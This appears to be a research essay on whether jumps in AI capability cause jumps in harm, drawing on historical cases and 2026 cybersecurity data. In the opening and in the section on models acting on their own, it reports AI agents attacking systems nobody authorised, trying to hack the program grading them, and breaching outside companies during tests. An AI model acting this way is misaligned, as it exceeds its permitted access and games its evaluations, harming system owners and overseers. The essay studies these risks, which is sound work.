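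Amodei was much less supportive of slowing down in January. *Dario Amodei The Adolescence of Technology*, a LessWrong discussion, quotes him calling stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would carry on. In September he gave two reasons for changing his mind. One was the acceleration since the summer, which he attributes mainly to AI's growing role in building AI. The other was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded them.

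Nobody was hurt in that incident, and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is a threshold argument, since the agents' misalignment stays the same and only their capability rises. He predicts that harm will rise steeply with capability between the models of mid-2026 and those of 2027.

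Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still rejects a complete pause but proposes legal speed limits to prevent full self-improvement. He also denies that AI has a fixed probability of causing disaster, because developers and governments can change the odds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from economic and social ones. But he considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate for superintelligence. If he is right, s is too low at any speed the company now contemplates.

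Gan calculates how productive safety research would have to be for pacing to work. The scenario takes its numbers from the AI Futures Project's judgements, including a 75% chance of irreversible loss of control at full speed. A regulator wants to cap the monthly risk at about 1%, or about 11% over a year, and to delay progress by no more than 12 months so that a rival doesn't catch up. Without protection, the final model's hazard is about 57 times the cap, so safety research has to halve it 5.8 times. With all of the developer's compute on safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the full reduction takes about 17 months.

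The regulator has 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 of delay. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, the developer would have to exceed the cap or miss the deadline. At a somewhat higher productivity, Gan finds a policy that meets both. The developer first puts all its compute into safety, then repeats its original development path, which takes a smaller share of its compute because the total has grown. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. Slowing down without the extra safety research would be a poor substitute, because a dangerous model does more harm the longer it operates.

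Nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in this sense. Kaplan describes a proposal by Pachocki for pacing development without that number. Companies would adopt common limits on pretraining loss and other measures, and would cross each limit only after their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers three series that could help, covering how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee agents, and how a company divides its compute. These series track effort and supervision, so a company would still have to judge how much danger each milestone removes.

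### Where is the threshold?

In each of these models, how the danger changes with capability is an assumption. The S-curve rises abruptly because its width is 2. With a width of 20, the chance of success would rise from 27% at 130 to 50% at 150, which is too gradual to call a threshold.

Variety among attackers and targets would also smooth the rise. If their midpoints were spread evenly between 130 and 170 instead of all at 150, the average chance of success would go from about 3.5% at 130 to 25% at 140 and 50% at 150. With the same invented numbers of attempts and defences, people would have plenty of warning, because they would see three or four harmful events a year at 130 and 25 a year at 140. AI may have less of this variety than human skill, because a single release gives millions of people the same new capability on the same day. Harm could also rise abruptly if an attack spreads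 by itself, since it could do little damage below some level of skill and enormous damage just above it.

Even people with inside access disagree about when a model has reached a stated threshold. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for the automation of AI research. METR had seen extensive private data when it wrote its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Because the threshold concerns research, crossing it would not show that a jump in harm was near.

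Narayanan and Kapoor argue against sudden effects because they see no clear dividing line in AI capability. They contrast AI with the first nuclear weapons, whose makers knew from the explosion that they had succeeded. But a threshold may exist even if people cannot recognise it in advance, and it would be more dangerous than one they can see.

For a single well-defined task, testers could look for the threshold before models reach it. On the S-curve, the logarithm of the odds of success rises in a straight line,

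ln(p/(1 − p)) = (C − 150)/2,

so two measurements from the harmless part of the curve are enough to locate the midpoint. A tester would need to detect a success rate of about one in 22,000 at 130 and one in 150 at 140. Software can repeat an attack tens of thousands of times in an isolated test environment, so this is feasible for some cyberattacks and out of the question for laboratory biology. The forecast would also assume that the line stays straight, and a new training method or tool could bend it before the model reached 150.

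## What happened to harm when earlier technologies broke from trend?

A model can show harm jumping, staying flat or falling after a break in capability, depending on the numbers the modeller picks. The history of earlier technologies is a partial check on such models. DNA sequencing, computing, nuclear weapons and illicit fentanyl each gave people much greater means to do something dangerous, and there is some record of the damage from each. Harm clearly broke from its trend only with fentanyl. The evidence for the other three is uneven, and the nuclear record includes no example of the harm that people fear most.

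### DNA sequencing

Reading a human genome cost about $95 million in 2001. Analysts often compare the fall in that cost with Moore's law, under which it would halve every two years. According to NHGRI, the US genome research institute, the cost began falling much faster than that in January 2008, when the institute's sequencing centres were moving to machines that read huge numbers of DNA fragments in parallel. DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs*, which republishes the institute's figures, puts the cost at about $3 million in January 2008 and $500 in 2022. At the pace of Moore's law, a genome would have cost about $23,000 in 2022, or 47 times as much.

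There is no data series on harm of similar quality to compare with this one. The two best-known biological attacks in the United States both came before the break. In 1984 members of a religious commune in Oregon put salmonella in salad bars and made 751 people ill, and in 2001 letters containing anthrax killed five people. No publicly known biological attack since 2008 has harmed as many people as the Oregon attack or killed as many as the letters. But even if the true rate of such attacks had doubled, from one every 20 years to one every ten, there would still be about a 17% chance of seeing none in the 18 years since.

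Laboratory accidents have done more damage, and the records are worse. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and the Russian government did not admit the leak until 1992. In 2019 a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, released bacteria that infected more than 10,000 people. Scientists and governments still disagree about whether COVID-19 began with a laboratory accident. If it did, that accident killed far more people than all the others combined. Until its origin is settled, nobody can say whether harm from laboratory accidents has broken from trend.

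The most likely reason attacks did not visibly rise is that sequencing machines only read DNA, while an attacker has to make a pathogen, grow it and spread it. The cost of writing DNA is more relevant. In 2017, Canadian researchers reported that they had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from mail-order DNA fragments for about $100,000. Cheap sequencing also helps defenders. Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Moderna settled on its vaccine design within days.

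### Computing and data breaches

Computing is a weaker test because its growth was steady. At the pace of Moore's law, chips became about 32 times as powerful between 2005 and 2015. Still, if harm follows capability closely, an increase that large should show up in some measure of harm.

In *Hype and heavy tails*, Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016) tested whether the typical size and daily number of US data breaches, in which an organisation exposes personal records through an attack or by mistake, changed over time. They fitted curves to 2,253 breaches of known size that became public between January 2005 and September 2015, and penalised each extra term in a curve to avoid mistaking noise for a trend. After this penalty, a flat line fitted best for malicious breaches, for accidental ones, and for the 214 breaches that exposed at least 500,000 records.

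Edwards and colleagues think the alarm about data breaches came largely from how much breaches vary in size. One industry report implied that the total number of exposed records had risen by 282% in a year. In simulations with no trend, a rise like that appeared in about 18% of year-to-year comparisons. They suggest that the real trend may have been flat because defenders improved about as fast as attackers. Sceptics about AI harm rely on the same offsetting effect.

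Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2015), in *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*, agree about frequency but not about size. They studied 619 breaches worldwide that each exposed more than 50,000 items of personal information between 2007 and April 2015. The number stayed at about 76 a year. To describe the sizes, they used a version of the Pareto distribution,

P(X > x) = (x/u)^(−α),

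where u is the 50,000 threshold and a smaller α means that very large breaches are more common. They also allowed for a maximum possible size. Their estimate of α fell from 0.57 in 2007 to 0.37 in 2015. By 2015 a breach above the threshold had a 10% chance of exposing more than ten million items. With the 2007 value of α, that chance is at most 5%.

The number of breaches stayed the same, but the share above ten million items at least doubled. The yearly rate of these very large breaches therefore at least doubled too, which a count of all breaches would not have shown.

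Hacks by outsiders account for the growth. Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette (2019), in *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond*, re-examined the dispute using US data up to September 2017. Large breaches of all kinds together still had no upward trend. But the number of hacks exposing more than 10,000 items grew by 8% a year, and the number exposing more than a million grew by 19% a year, or roughly tenfold over the period. Edwards and colleagues had grouped hacks with thefts by insiders and card fraud, and only 469 of their 781 malicious breaches were hacks.

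They also could not count undisclosed breaches. The largest breach in their data exposed 130 million records, in 2009. Hackers stole data on nearly three billion Yahoo accounts in 2013, but the public did not learn of it until 2016. The model gave a 16% chance of at least one malicious breach of 130 million records or more in the three years from September 2015. In that time, Yahoo disclosed two and the credit agency Equifax disclosed a third. If such breaches occur independently, the model's odds of three or more were below one in a thousand. The trend was flat partly because of when the worst breaches were disclosed.

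Eling, Ibragimov and Ning (2023), in *Time dynamics of cyber risk*, tried to correct for such delays. In their main database, compiled by Advisen, an average of 182 days passed before anyone noticed an incident, and another 836 days before it entered the database. The corrected data showed malicious incidents growing exponentially for two decades. Their test for structural breaks found four in the monthly counts, but most of these apparent breaks came from fitting straight lines to exponential growth. On a logarithmic scale, the counts rose in a nearly straight line apart from a dip in 2018 and 2019. They found no general shift towards costlier incidents, although the most extreme malicious losses had become more common relative to the rest.

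Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) runs to 2024 but uses the same database, since renamed, so it is not independent confirmation. Publicly reported incidents rose from about 450 a quarter in 2008 to about 3,000. The modelled chance that a typical organisation has an incident in a year rose from 2.5% to 9.3%. The counts levelled off from about 2013 and climbed again from about 2019, which Cyentia attributes mainly to ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

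By 2019, criminals had found a more profitable business in ransoms, which cryptocurrency made easier to collect. Chips did not suddenly improve that year, so in terms of the misuse model, the number of attempts rose without a break in the tools. The damage also shifted towards weaker targets. The chance of an incident more than doubled for organisations with revenue under $1 billion and fell for those above $100 billion. Cyentia Institute speculates that one reason may be the larger organisations' bigger security budgets.

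### Nuclear weapons and war

The destructive power of a single weapon changed more abruptly than any other capability in this comparison. The largest conventional bombs of the Second World War exploded with the force of roughly ten tons of TNT or less. The Hiroshima bomb had the force of about 15,000 tons, and a US test in 1954 reached 15 million. Power per weapon therefore rose more than a thousandfold in 1945 and another thousandfold within nine years.

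Wars did not become more frequent. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) covers the 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003 and killed at least 1,000 people in battle. It counts a war as large if it is in the top quarter by battle deaths, which means at least 26,625. Nineteen large wars began from 1823 to 1939, about one every six years, compared with five from 1940 to 2003, about one every 13 years.

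Researchers dispute whether that decline is a structural break. Clauset kept the dates of all 95 wars, gave each one a size drawn at random from the historical list, and repeated this many times. In about 62% of these simulated histories, some stretch of 64 years or more had no more than five large wars. An unchanging process would therefore usually produce a quiet spell like the one after 1945 at some point. Clauset calculates that the post-war pattern would have to last about another century to be distinguishable from chance. He rules out a dramatic change, but not a smaller one.

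If large wars arrive at random at their average rate for the whole record, the chance of five or fewer in one particular 64-year period is about 15%. The chance of such a period occurring at some point in the record is nearer 62%. The first figure applies to someone who chose 1945 because of the bomb, before looking at the deaths, and the second to someone who chose it because wars became rarer. Neither is small enough to establish a break, though the first is considerably more compatible with one.

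Researchers who use more of the data do find a change. In *Statistical sightings of better angels*, Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020) modelled the sizes of all the wars, not only the largest, and found that the distribution most likely shifted in 1950. Hjort told Apollon, the University of Oslo's research magazine, that the break could also have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War, but that the difference between the earlier and later wars is clear. An earlier analysis by Hjort pointed to 1965, according to *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (2019), a preprint by Fagan, Knight, MacKay and Wood. The published version, *Change point analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2020), also reports changes in the early to mid-nineteenth century, before nuclear weapons existed.

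If there was a break in the battle-death series, its date is uncertain by about 30 years. The creation of the United Nations and the American alliances, the end of the European empires and the growth of trade all fall within that period. Deterrence is a plausible explanation for fewer large wars, but the series cannot separate its effect from theirs.

None of these studies can measure how bad a nuclear war would be, because no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945 and every battle death since then came from other weapons. Suppose deterrence halved the number of large wars, from 16 a century to 8, but the chance of a large war killing a tenth of humanity rose from one in 1,000 to one in 100. Wars that deadly would then be five times as frequent, at 0.08 a century, but there would still be a 94% chance of seeing none in 80 years, and historians would report that the world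 had become more peaceful. Even the higher rate is below Steinhardt's 0.2 a century for events of that size from all causes, so the change could not be detected from his historical count either.

### Fentanyl

Fentanyl is an opioid about 50 times as potent as heroin. Chemists first made it around 1960, and hospitals have used it for decades. The potency of what US heroin users bought jumped after 2013, when traffickers began to supply fentanyl in bulk. Chinese sellers shipped it by post, and Mexican groups later made it from imported chemicals. US crime laboratories identified it in about 1,000 drug samples in 2013 and more than 5,000 in 2014.

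Deaths rose in the same year. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counts deaths that involve synthetic opioids other than methadone, most of which now involve fentanyl. The count stayed at around 3,000 a year from 2009 to 2013, then rose to about 5,500 in 2014, 19,000 in 2016 and nearly 74,000 in 2022. From 2013 to 2022, it grew by an average of about 42% a year.

The break in all overdose deaths is smaller than the break in fentanyl deaths. Total overdose deaths had been growing by about 7% a year since 1999, and they grew by about 12% a year from 2013 to 2017. Fentanyl partly replaced heroin and prescription pills, and some of the people it killed would otherwise have died from those drugs. Looking only at fentanyl deaths would therefore overstate how much the new supply changed the total.

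Two comparisons suggest that the timing was not a coincidence. An earlier wave of illicit fentanyl killed about 1,000 Americans between 2005 and 2007, and it faded after the Mexican authorities closed a single laboratory in Toluca. The drug was just as potent then, but one raid could cut off the supply. The later wave also varied by region. It began mostly in the eastern states, where dealers sold heroin as a white powder that mixed easily with fentanyl. Western states, where heroin usually came as a dark tar, had a much smaller rise until about 2019.

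The harm appeared quickly because people were already taking illicit opioids. Suppose a million people each take one twice a day, for a total of 730 million doses a year. If one dose in 100,000 is fatal, 7,300 people die, and if the risk rises to one in 10,000, 73,000 die. These deaths can happen without anyone wanting them. Dealers wanted a cheaper product that was easier to smuggle, and many buyers did not know what they were taking.

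Naloxone, a medicine that reverses opioid overdoses, existed throughout, but this defence took years to reach most of the people likely to witness an overdose. Deaths involving synthetic opioids fell to about 48,000 in 2024. Researchers disagree about how much of the fall was due to naloxone, treatment, a weaker drug supply, or the earlier deaths of so many of the people at greatest risk.

### Why fentanyl was different

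| Case | Access | Intent | Defence | Delay | Harm series |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | Thousands of laboratories | Very few people want an epidemic | The same machines identify new pathogens | Unknown | No visible break, in a very poor record |
| Computing | Almost everyone | Many criminals want money | Strong at large firms, weaker at small ones | Months or years before a breach is known | Steady growth in hacks, faster after ransomware |
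| Nuclear weapons | Nine states | Mostly to deter other states | Threat of retaliation | No use in war since 1945 | Fewer large wars, but far greater possible severity |
| Fentanyl | Many traffickers and millions of existing users | Profit, with no wish to kill | Naloxone, which spread slowly | Less than a year | Clear upward break |

Fentanyl combined wide access with profit for the seller, a dangerous activity that people already repeated millions of times a week, and a defence that few of them had at hand. Wide access alone doesn't explain the difference in harm, because computers are far more widespread than fentanyl. Ransomware shared the profit motive and found many poorly defended victims, and it came closest to causing a break in harm from computing. Nuclear weapons had none of these features. They are expensive, nobody makes money by firing one, and the owner can expect retaliation.

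Malicious intent is a poor guide to harm, since deaths broke from trend most clearly in the case where almost nobody was trying to kill. People who estimate the danger from AI by counting would-be terrorists could miss harm that spreads through ordinary commerce.

The fentanyl case also supports the inference from capability to harm, but only in a narrow form. A chart of the most potent opioid that chemists could make would have shown nothing unusual in 2013, because the break was in supply. If AI follows this pattern, harm would jump when a dangerous capability becomes cheap and easy to get, which could happen long after it first appears in a model. For weapons, the worrying change would be something like Bostrom's "easy nukes", a hypothetical in which nuclear weapons are easy to make, since nuclear restraint depends on having few owners who all fear retaliation.

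### How much can four cases show?

Four cases are too few to estimate how often a break in capability leads to a break in harm. Even if they were a random sample, one success in four would give a 95% interval of 0.6% to 81% for the true share. They are not a random sample, because people remember fentanyl for the number of people it killed, and nuclear weapons partly because the expected war did not come. A list that included cars, machine guns and cigarette-rolling machines would make the inference look much stronger. The count also depends on which studies a reader trusts, since someone who trusts Eling and colleagues more than Edwards and colleagues might count computing as a partial success.

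Records of harm usually leave out near misses, and Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette argue that this throws away useful evidence. Their example is the 2011 tsunami, which struck two Japanese nuclear power stations. Fukushima Daini happened to keep one external power line and avoided disaster, while neighbouring Fukushima Daiichi lost all its power and melted down. Daini adds nothing to a count of accidents, whether it was better designed or only luckier. Near misses under nuclear deterrence go uncounted in the same way. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was false, and the year counts as one without a nuclear war.

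A catastrophe that kills everyone leaves no one to record it. If there were many copies of the world since 1945, each with a 1% chance per year of such a war, about 45% of them would still have people in them after 80 years. With a yearly chance of 0.1%, about 92% would. Historians in every surviving world would count zero such wars, whichever rate applied. Philosophers disagree about whether those historians may treat their survival as evidence for the lower rate. If they may not, they cannot use the absence of such wars to infer which rate applies to their world. The problem is much smaller for catastrophes that leave most people alive, which is one reason the overdose figures are much more informative than the nuclear ones.

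## What has happened to recorded harm since AI sped up?

Cybersecurity offers the best current test of whether a jump in AI capability raises harm, because attacks happen every day and people count several of the steps that lead to them. An attacker needs a software flaw and an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to do something the owner did not allow. The attacker then uses the exploit on a real system, and some of those attacks cost people money or expose their data. In 2026 the counts rose at every step, but by very different amounts, and the records are worst for the last step, the harm itself.

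### Skill

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and, through Project Glasswing, gave it to organisations that would use it to secure important software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks into a cyber version of the ECI. On that scale, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the straight-line trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. These leads could be a one-off jump in level, and Claude Mythos 5, released two months after Mythos Preview, was only modestly better.

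Most of those benchmarks measure how well a model writes exploits for flaws that someone has already found. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* describes a test of that skill, in which Anthropic had the model work backwards from published security fixes. It crashed Windows using 18 of 21 flaws in the system's core. It also wrote eight distinct exploits, each in under six hours and for about $2,000. Such work used to take weeks. Most cyberattacks use flaws that the victim could already have fixed, and faster exploits leave owners less time to install the fix.

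It is much less clear that Mythos Preview was a leap in *finding* flaws. Leading models already score close to the maximum on every benchmark for this that Epoch AI knows of. In curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already scanned, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the newer one mainly raises fewer false alarms and judges severity better.

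AI models have kept getting better at hacking since then. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two models have solved the hardest hacking test that the UK's AI Security Institute has built, a network with no deliberately planted flaws. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded on December 1 with a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

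### Flaws disclosed

Epoch AI also tracks how many serious flaws 21 large software organisations publish each month. Before Mythos Preview, the highest monthly total was about 490. The total reached about 1,550 in June 2026 and 2,500 in July, about five times the earlier high.

Some of that rise came from people searching more. Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in free use of Anthropic's models, and OpenAI started a similar effort. A company that runs five times as many searches could find five times as many flaws without better tools. Epoch AI thinks better tools almost certainly explain part of the rise, but it can't tell how much each cause contributed.

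Counts of all published flaws show a smaller jump. Loupia (2026), in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025*, reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted more than 100,000 flaws in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, and that researchers had found most of them with AI's help. The count exceeded a mid-year forecast of roughly 66,000, which was itself 46% above the original forecast (APNIC, *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch*, 2026). Glasswing directly accounted for very few of the flaws. VulnCheck credits Anthropic with 442 of the year's total, about 0.5%, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*.

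A disclosed flaw is not yet a harm, because it existed before anyone reported it, sometimes for many years, and the report lets the owner fix it. The surge in disclosures may also be temporary. Researchers at Cisco Talos, a security unit of the network company Cisco, expect it to level off once AI has worked through the stock of old code (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*).

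### Flaws that attackers used

By mid-November attackers had exploited about 1.4% of the year's flaws, the same share as in the first half. If the total number of flaws doubles and the share stays the same, the number exploited doubles too, for example from 700 out of 50,000 to 1,400 out of 100,000. The steady share is therefore less reassuring than reports often suggest.

The actual rise since 2025 was smaller than that, because the share had fallen. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) puts it at 1.9% in the first half of 2025. Three catalogues of exploited flaws, which use different rules, all show an increase:

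| Catalogue | 2025 | 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | 884 | 1,363 by November 13 | 78% |
| Google | 127 | 141 by the end of August | 67% |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | 224 | 324 by November 27 | 45% |

The increases for VulnCheck and Google compare monthly averages. VulnCheck's figures come from VulnCheck (2026) and Cornelißen, and Google's come from Greig (2026), in *Google*. The 45% for the US list is KBY Technologies' calculation in *CISA KEV 2026* (2026).

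Most of the rise in VulnCheck's count seems to have come after June. In *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) found 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of the year, only 10% more than in the previous six months, while disclosures grew by 45%. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within a month of publication, nearly the same number as in 2024 and 2025. Of 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI, attackers had used 14, or 1.3%. Garrity concluded that the effect of AI was "real but modest", and warned that attackers often take months to use a flaw.

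That warning looks right. If VulnCheck counted the same way all year, it added 868 exploited flaws between July 1 and November 13, or about 195 a month, up from 82 a month before that. Someone who stopped at the June figures would have seen a jump in capability and disclosures with hardly any effect on attacks. Delays like this are a problem for any claim that harm has stayed flat after a recent break.

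Still, more disclosures do not automatically bring more attacks. Microsoft published an average of about 100 flaws a month before June 2026, then 975 in September and 1,415 in October. By Talos's count, attackers had already used three of the September flaws and one of the October flaws when Microsoft published them. Google's researchers think attackers are mostly using AI to study published fixes and write exploits for known, high-risk flaws faster. Mythos Preview showed its clearest lead in that skill.

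These catalogues also count each flaw once, however much damage it caused, so a flaw that one gang tried against one server adds as much to the total as one that shut down a thousand hospitals. The total also depends on the catalogue. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes attacks on OpenEMR, a medical records program used by an estimated 100,000 healthcare providers. Within a day of VulnCheck publishing flaws in the program, attackers were using five of them. VulnCheck eventually saw attacks on eight, none of which was on the US government's list. It saw them because it had set up decoy servers, where attacks harm no patients, so its count can rise just because it watches more closely.

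### Attacks and breaches

On November 3, British officials said experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with disclosures (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but gave no number. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the attackers use software that lets AI agents run hacking campaigns. Most of this software was written for companies that test their own defences. The attackers pair it with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to closed ones.

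The NCSC saw nothing new in the weaknesses these attackers exploit, and says ordinary good practice would prevent nearly all of the attacks. The agents work faster than people, search more exhaustively and cost little to run. In the misuse model, this looks like more and faster attempts against targets that were already weak. It also resembles the fentanyl case, in which harm jumped when the drug became cheap and plentiful rather than when it was first made.

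The best numbers come from Japan, where companies must report leaks of personal data to the Personal Information Protection Commission. Its *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026) breaks down reported leaks through unauthorised access by month and by number of people affected.

| 2026 | Reports | Over 1 million people affected | Number affected unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 6 | 5 |
| May | 163 | 0 | 11 |
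| June | 185 | 1 | 15 |
| July | 212 | 2 | 10 |
| August | 235 | 5 | 15 |
| September | 303 | 5 | 57 |
| October 1–16 | 830 | 22 | 197 |

Reports rose from about 10 a day in September to 52 a day in early October. The previous fiscal year had 1,256 in total, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). No other harm series from 2026 shows a break this sharp.

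Large leaks increased more than small ones. Leaks affecting up to 100,000 people were about six times as frequent in early October as from April to September, and those affecting more than a million were about 13 times as frequent. The regulator's total of 260 million affected people is about twice Japan's population because it counts many people more than once.

The table is not a reliable count of attacks. When a company hires a contractor to handle its data, both may report the same leak. Companies also have to report suspected leaks. In nearly a quarter of the October reports, the company did not yet know how many people were affected, compared with 9% before. Some of these may turn out not to be leaks. Publicity about the first leaks may also have led other companies to check their systems.

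A single attack can distort such a series, as a later incident shows. On November 13 an attack on KARTE, an information service run by the Japanese firm Plaid, caused breaches at about 2,200 companies (*Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026)). If all of them filed reports, the regulator's count would rise by more than it did from April to mid-October. A private survey recorded 237 breach cases in Japan that November, 52 of them at providers of shared business services such as KARTE. Until the summer, such providers had accounted for fewer than ten cases a month.

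I doubt that repeated reports explain the whole October jump, since the average attack would have had to produce five times as many reports as in September. I'm less sure how much of the jump is due to AI. *Double Trouble* (2026) describes many of the Japanese attacks as powered by AI tools, but the regulator's table does not record which tools the attackers used. The timing fits the British account. It fits the April jump in frontier capability only with a six-month delay, during which cheap models improved and attackers adopted the new software.

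American officials have issued warnings but no comparable count. The FBI had already issued an alert about Artex, the most prominent of the attack programs the NCSC names. On December 5 the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, as Newsweek reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026). This warning adds little to the record of losses, because a campaign can target a power company without damaging it.

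Experts disagree about whether AI is helping attackers or defenders more. Garrity judged in the summer that access to frontier models was more likely to help defenders. The NCSC's David Chismon expects AI to favour attackers in the short term, because automated defences are not yet mature. The autumn figures support Chismon's view for neglected systems. They show little either way for well-maintained systems, because breach reports don't record failed attacks.

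### A near miss and a very large theft

On October 21, 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Researchers had found the flaws in audits using OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that word of the flaws had leaked early and that organizations including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites. Within five days of the fixes, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of mass exploitation.

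The two PHP flaws are two entries in a list of more than 100,000, but they could have caused far more damage than almost any other entry. A count of losses would include very little of that possible damage. The case supports the sceptics' view that defenders can respond in time, but it is only one case, and five days is a short time to look for attacks.

The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October caused a loss of about $6.3 billion. The FBI blamed North Korea, as The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). According to Futurism's account of Binance's own investigation, the thieves prepared for months, including by using sham job interviews and hijacking an AI tool. The security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that this tool, which belonged to Binance, was the only new element, and that the thieves could have done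 everything else without AI.

On the public facts, I think the theft probably doesn't count as an AI catastrophe under the California and New York laws. The loss is more than six times their $1 billion threshold, if stolen cryptocurrency counts as lost property, but the laws also require a frontier model to have done one of the listed things. One is carrying out a theft without meaningful human oversight, whereas people planned this theft over months. Another is evading its user's control. Binance did lose control of its tool, but only because thieves took the tool over. My conclusion could change if an investigation found that a frontier model had done most of the stealing unsupervised.

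If the Binance theft is counted, it would be the first AI catastrophe of this severity, and the yearly number would have risen from zero to one. That would be weak evidence of a break, because thefts above the threshold were already possible without the new models. In February 2025, before the jump in AI hacking skill, thieves whom the FBI also linked to North Korea took about $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit. AI's contribution to the Binance theft is the difference between what the thieves took and what they would have taken without AI, and nobody has estimated that difference.

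### Models that acted on their own

Some intrusions in 2026 had no human attacker. In late July OpenAI reported the Hugging Face intrusion that Amodei later cited as a reason for slowing AI development. Epoch AI notes that two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, combined at least three previously unknown flaws to break in during a cybersecurity test. METR has published an independent investigation of how the agents behaved. Anthropic then reported that its models had compromised outside companies' systems several times during tests, though without exploiting complex flaws. In September, according to a brief in The Record, Google said that Gemini had breached three companies in a security test.

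Three leading developers disclosed the same kind of event within a few months. Models had become capable enough to do this, and developers were running demanding tests on them. But OpenAI's announcement may also have prompted the other companies to look for similar cases, so the disclosures may be more clustered than the events themselves. The number of tests each company ran would help settle this, because ten intrusions in a thousand tests imply a very different risk from ten in a million.

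The known damage in these cases was small. They matter more for the kind of harm they represent, because an estimate based on the number of criminals would have left them out.

### Counting AI incidents

Several projects try to count every kind of harm from AI. The best known is the AI Incident Database, whose editors collect reports, mostly from the news, of events in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives the database's counts as 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that sorts news articles automatically.

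A rise of 55% in a year looks like a break in harm, but the recorded number depends on more than the number of harmful events:

recorded incidents = N × r × d,

where N is the number of harmful events that involve AI, r is the chance that somebody publicly reports the AI's part in one, and d is the share of those reports that fit the database's definition. Suppose that N stays at 1,000 and every report fits. If r rises from 23.3% to 36.2%, the database goes from 233 incidents to 362 with no change in the world.

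Media attention has probably raised r. When AI is in the news, journalists ask whether it was involved in a fraud or a suicide that they would once have reported without mentioning software. Other factors can lower r. Faked videos of politicians become less newsworthy as they become more common, and companies have reasons to keep quiet about their own failures.

The definition causes a separate problem as AI use becomes common. Suppose a country has 10,000 online frauds every year, and the share in which the criminal uses a chatbot to write the messages grows from 10% to 90%. "AI frauds" rise from 1,000 to 9,000, but the number of victims stays the same. Total fraud is the better series for detecting a change in harm. For the same reason, Japan's count of all data leaks is more useful than a count of leaks attributed to AI, even though it doesn't show the cause.

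Cybersecurity data have similar faults. The public list of flaws has grown partly because more organisations may now add to it, which is why the website Zero Day Clock does not divide the number of exploited flaws by the number disclosed. The falling share in VulnCheck's figures could therefore reflect a longer list as well as safer software. Garrity attributes much of the rise in exploited flaws since 2024 to companies that began registering flaws in WordPress plugins (small add-ons for websites) on a large scale. Past totals also change. In Epoch AI's data, revisions raised the record month before Mythos Preview from about 440 serious flaws to 490. Comparing the July total with the unrevised figure would have made a fivefold rise look almost sixfold.

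### Small harms and catastrophes

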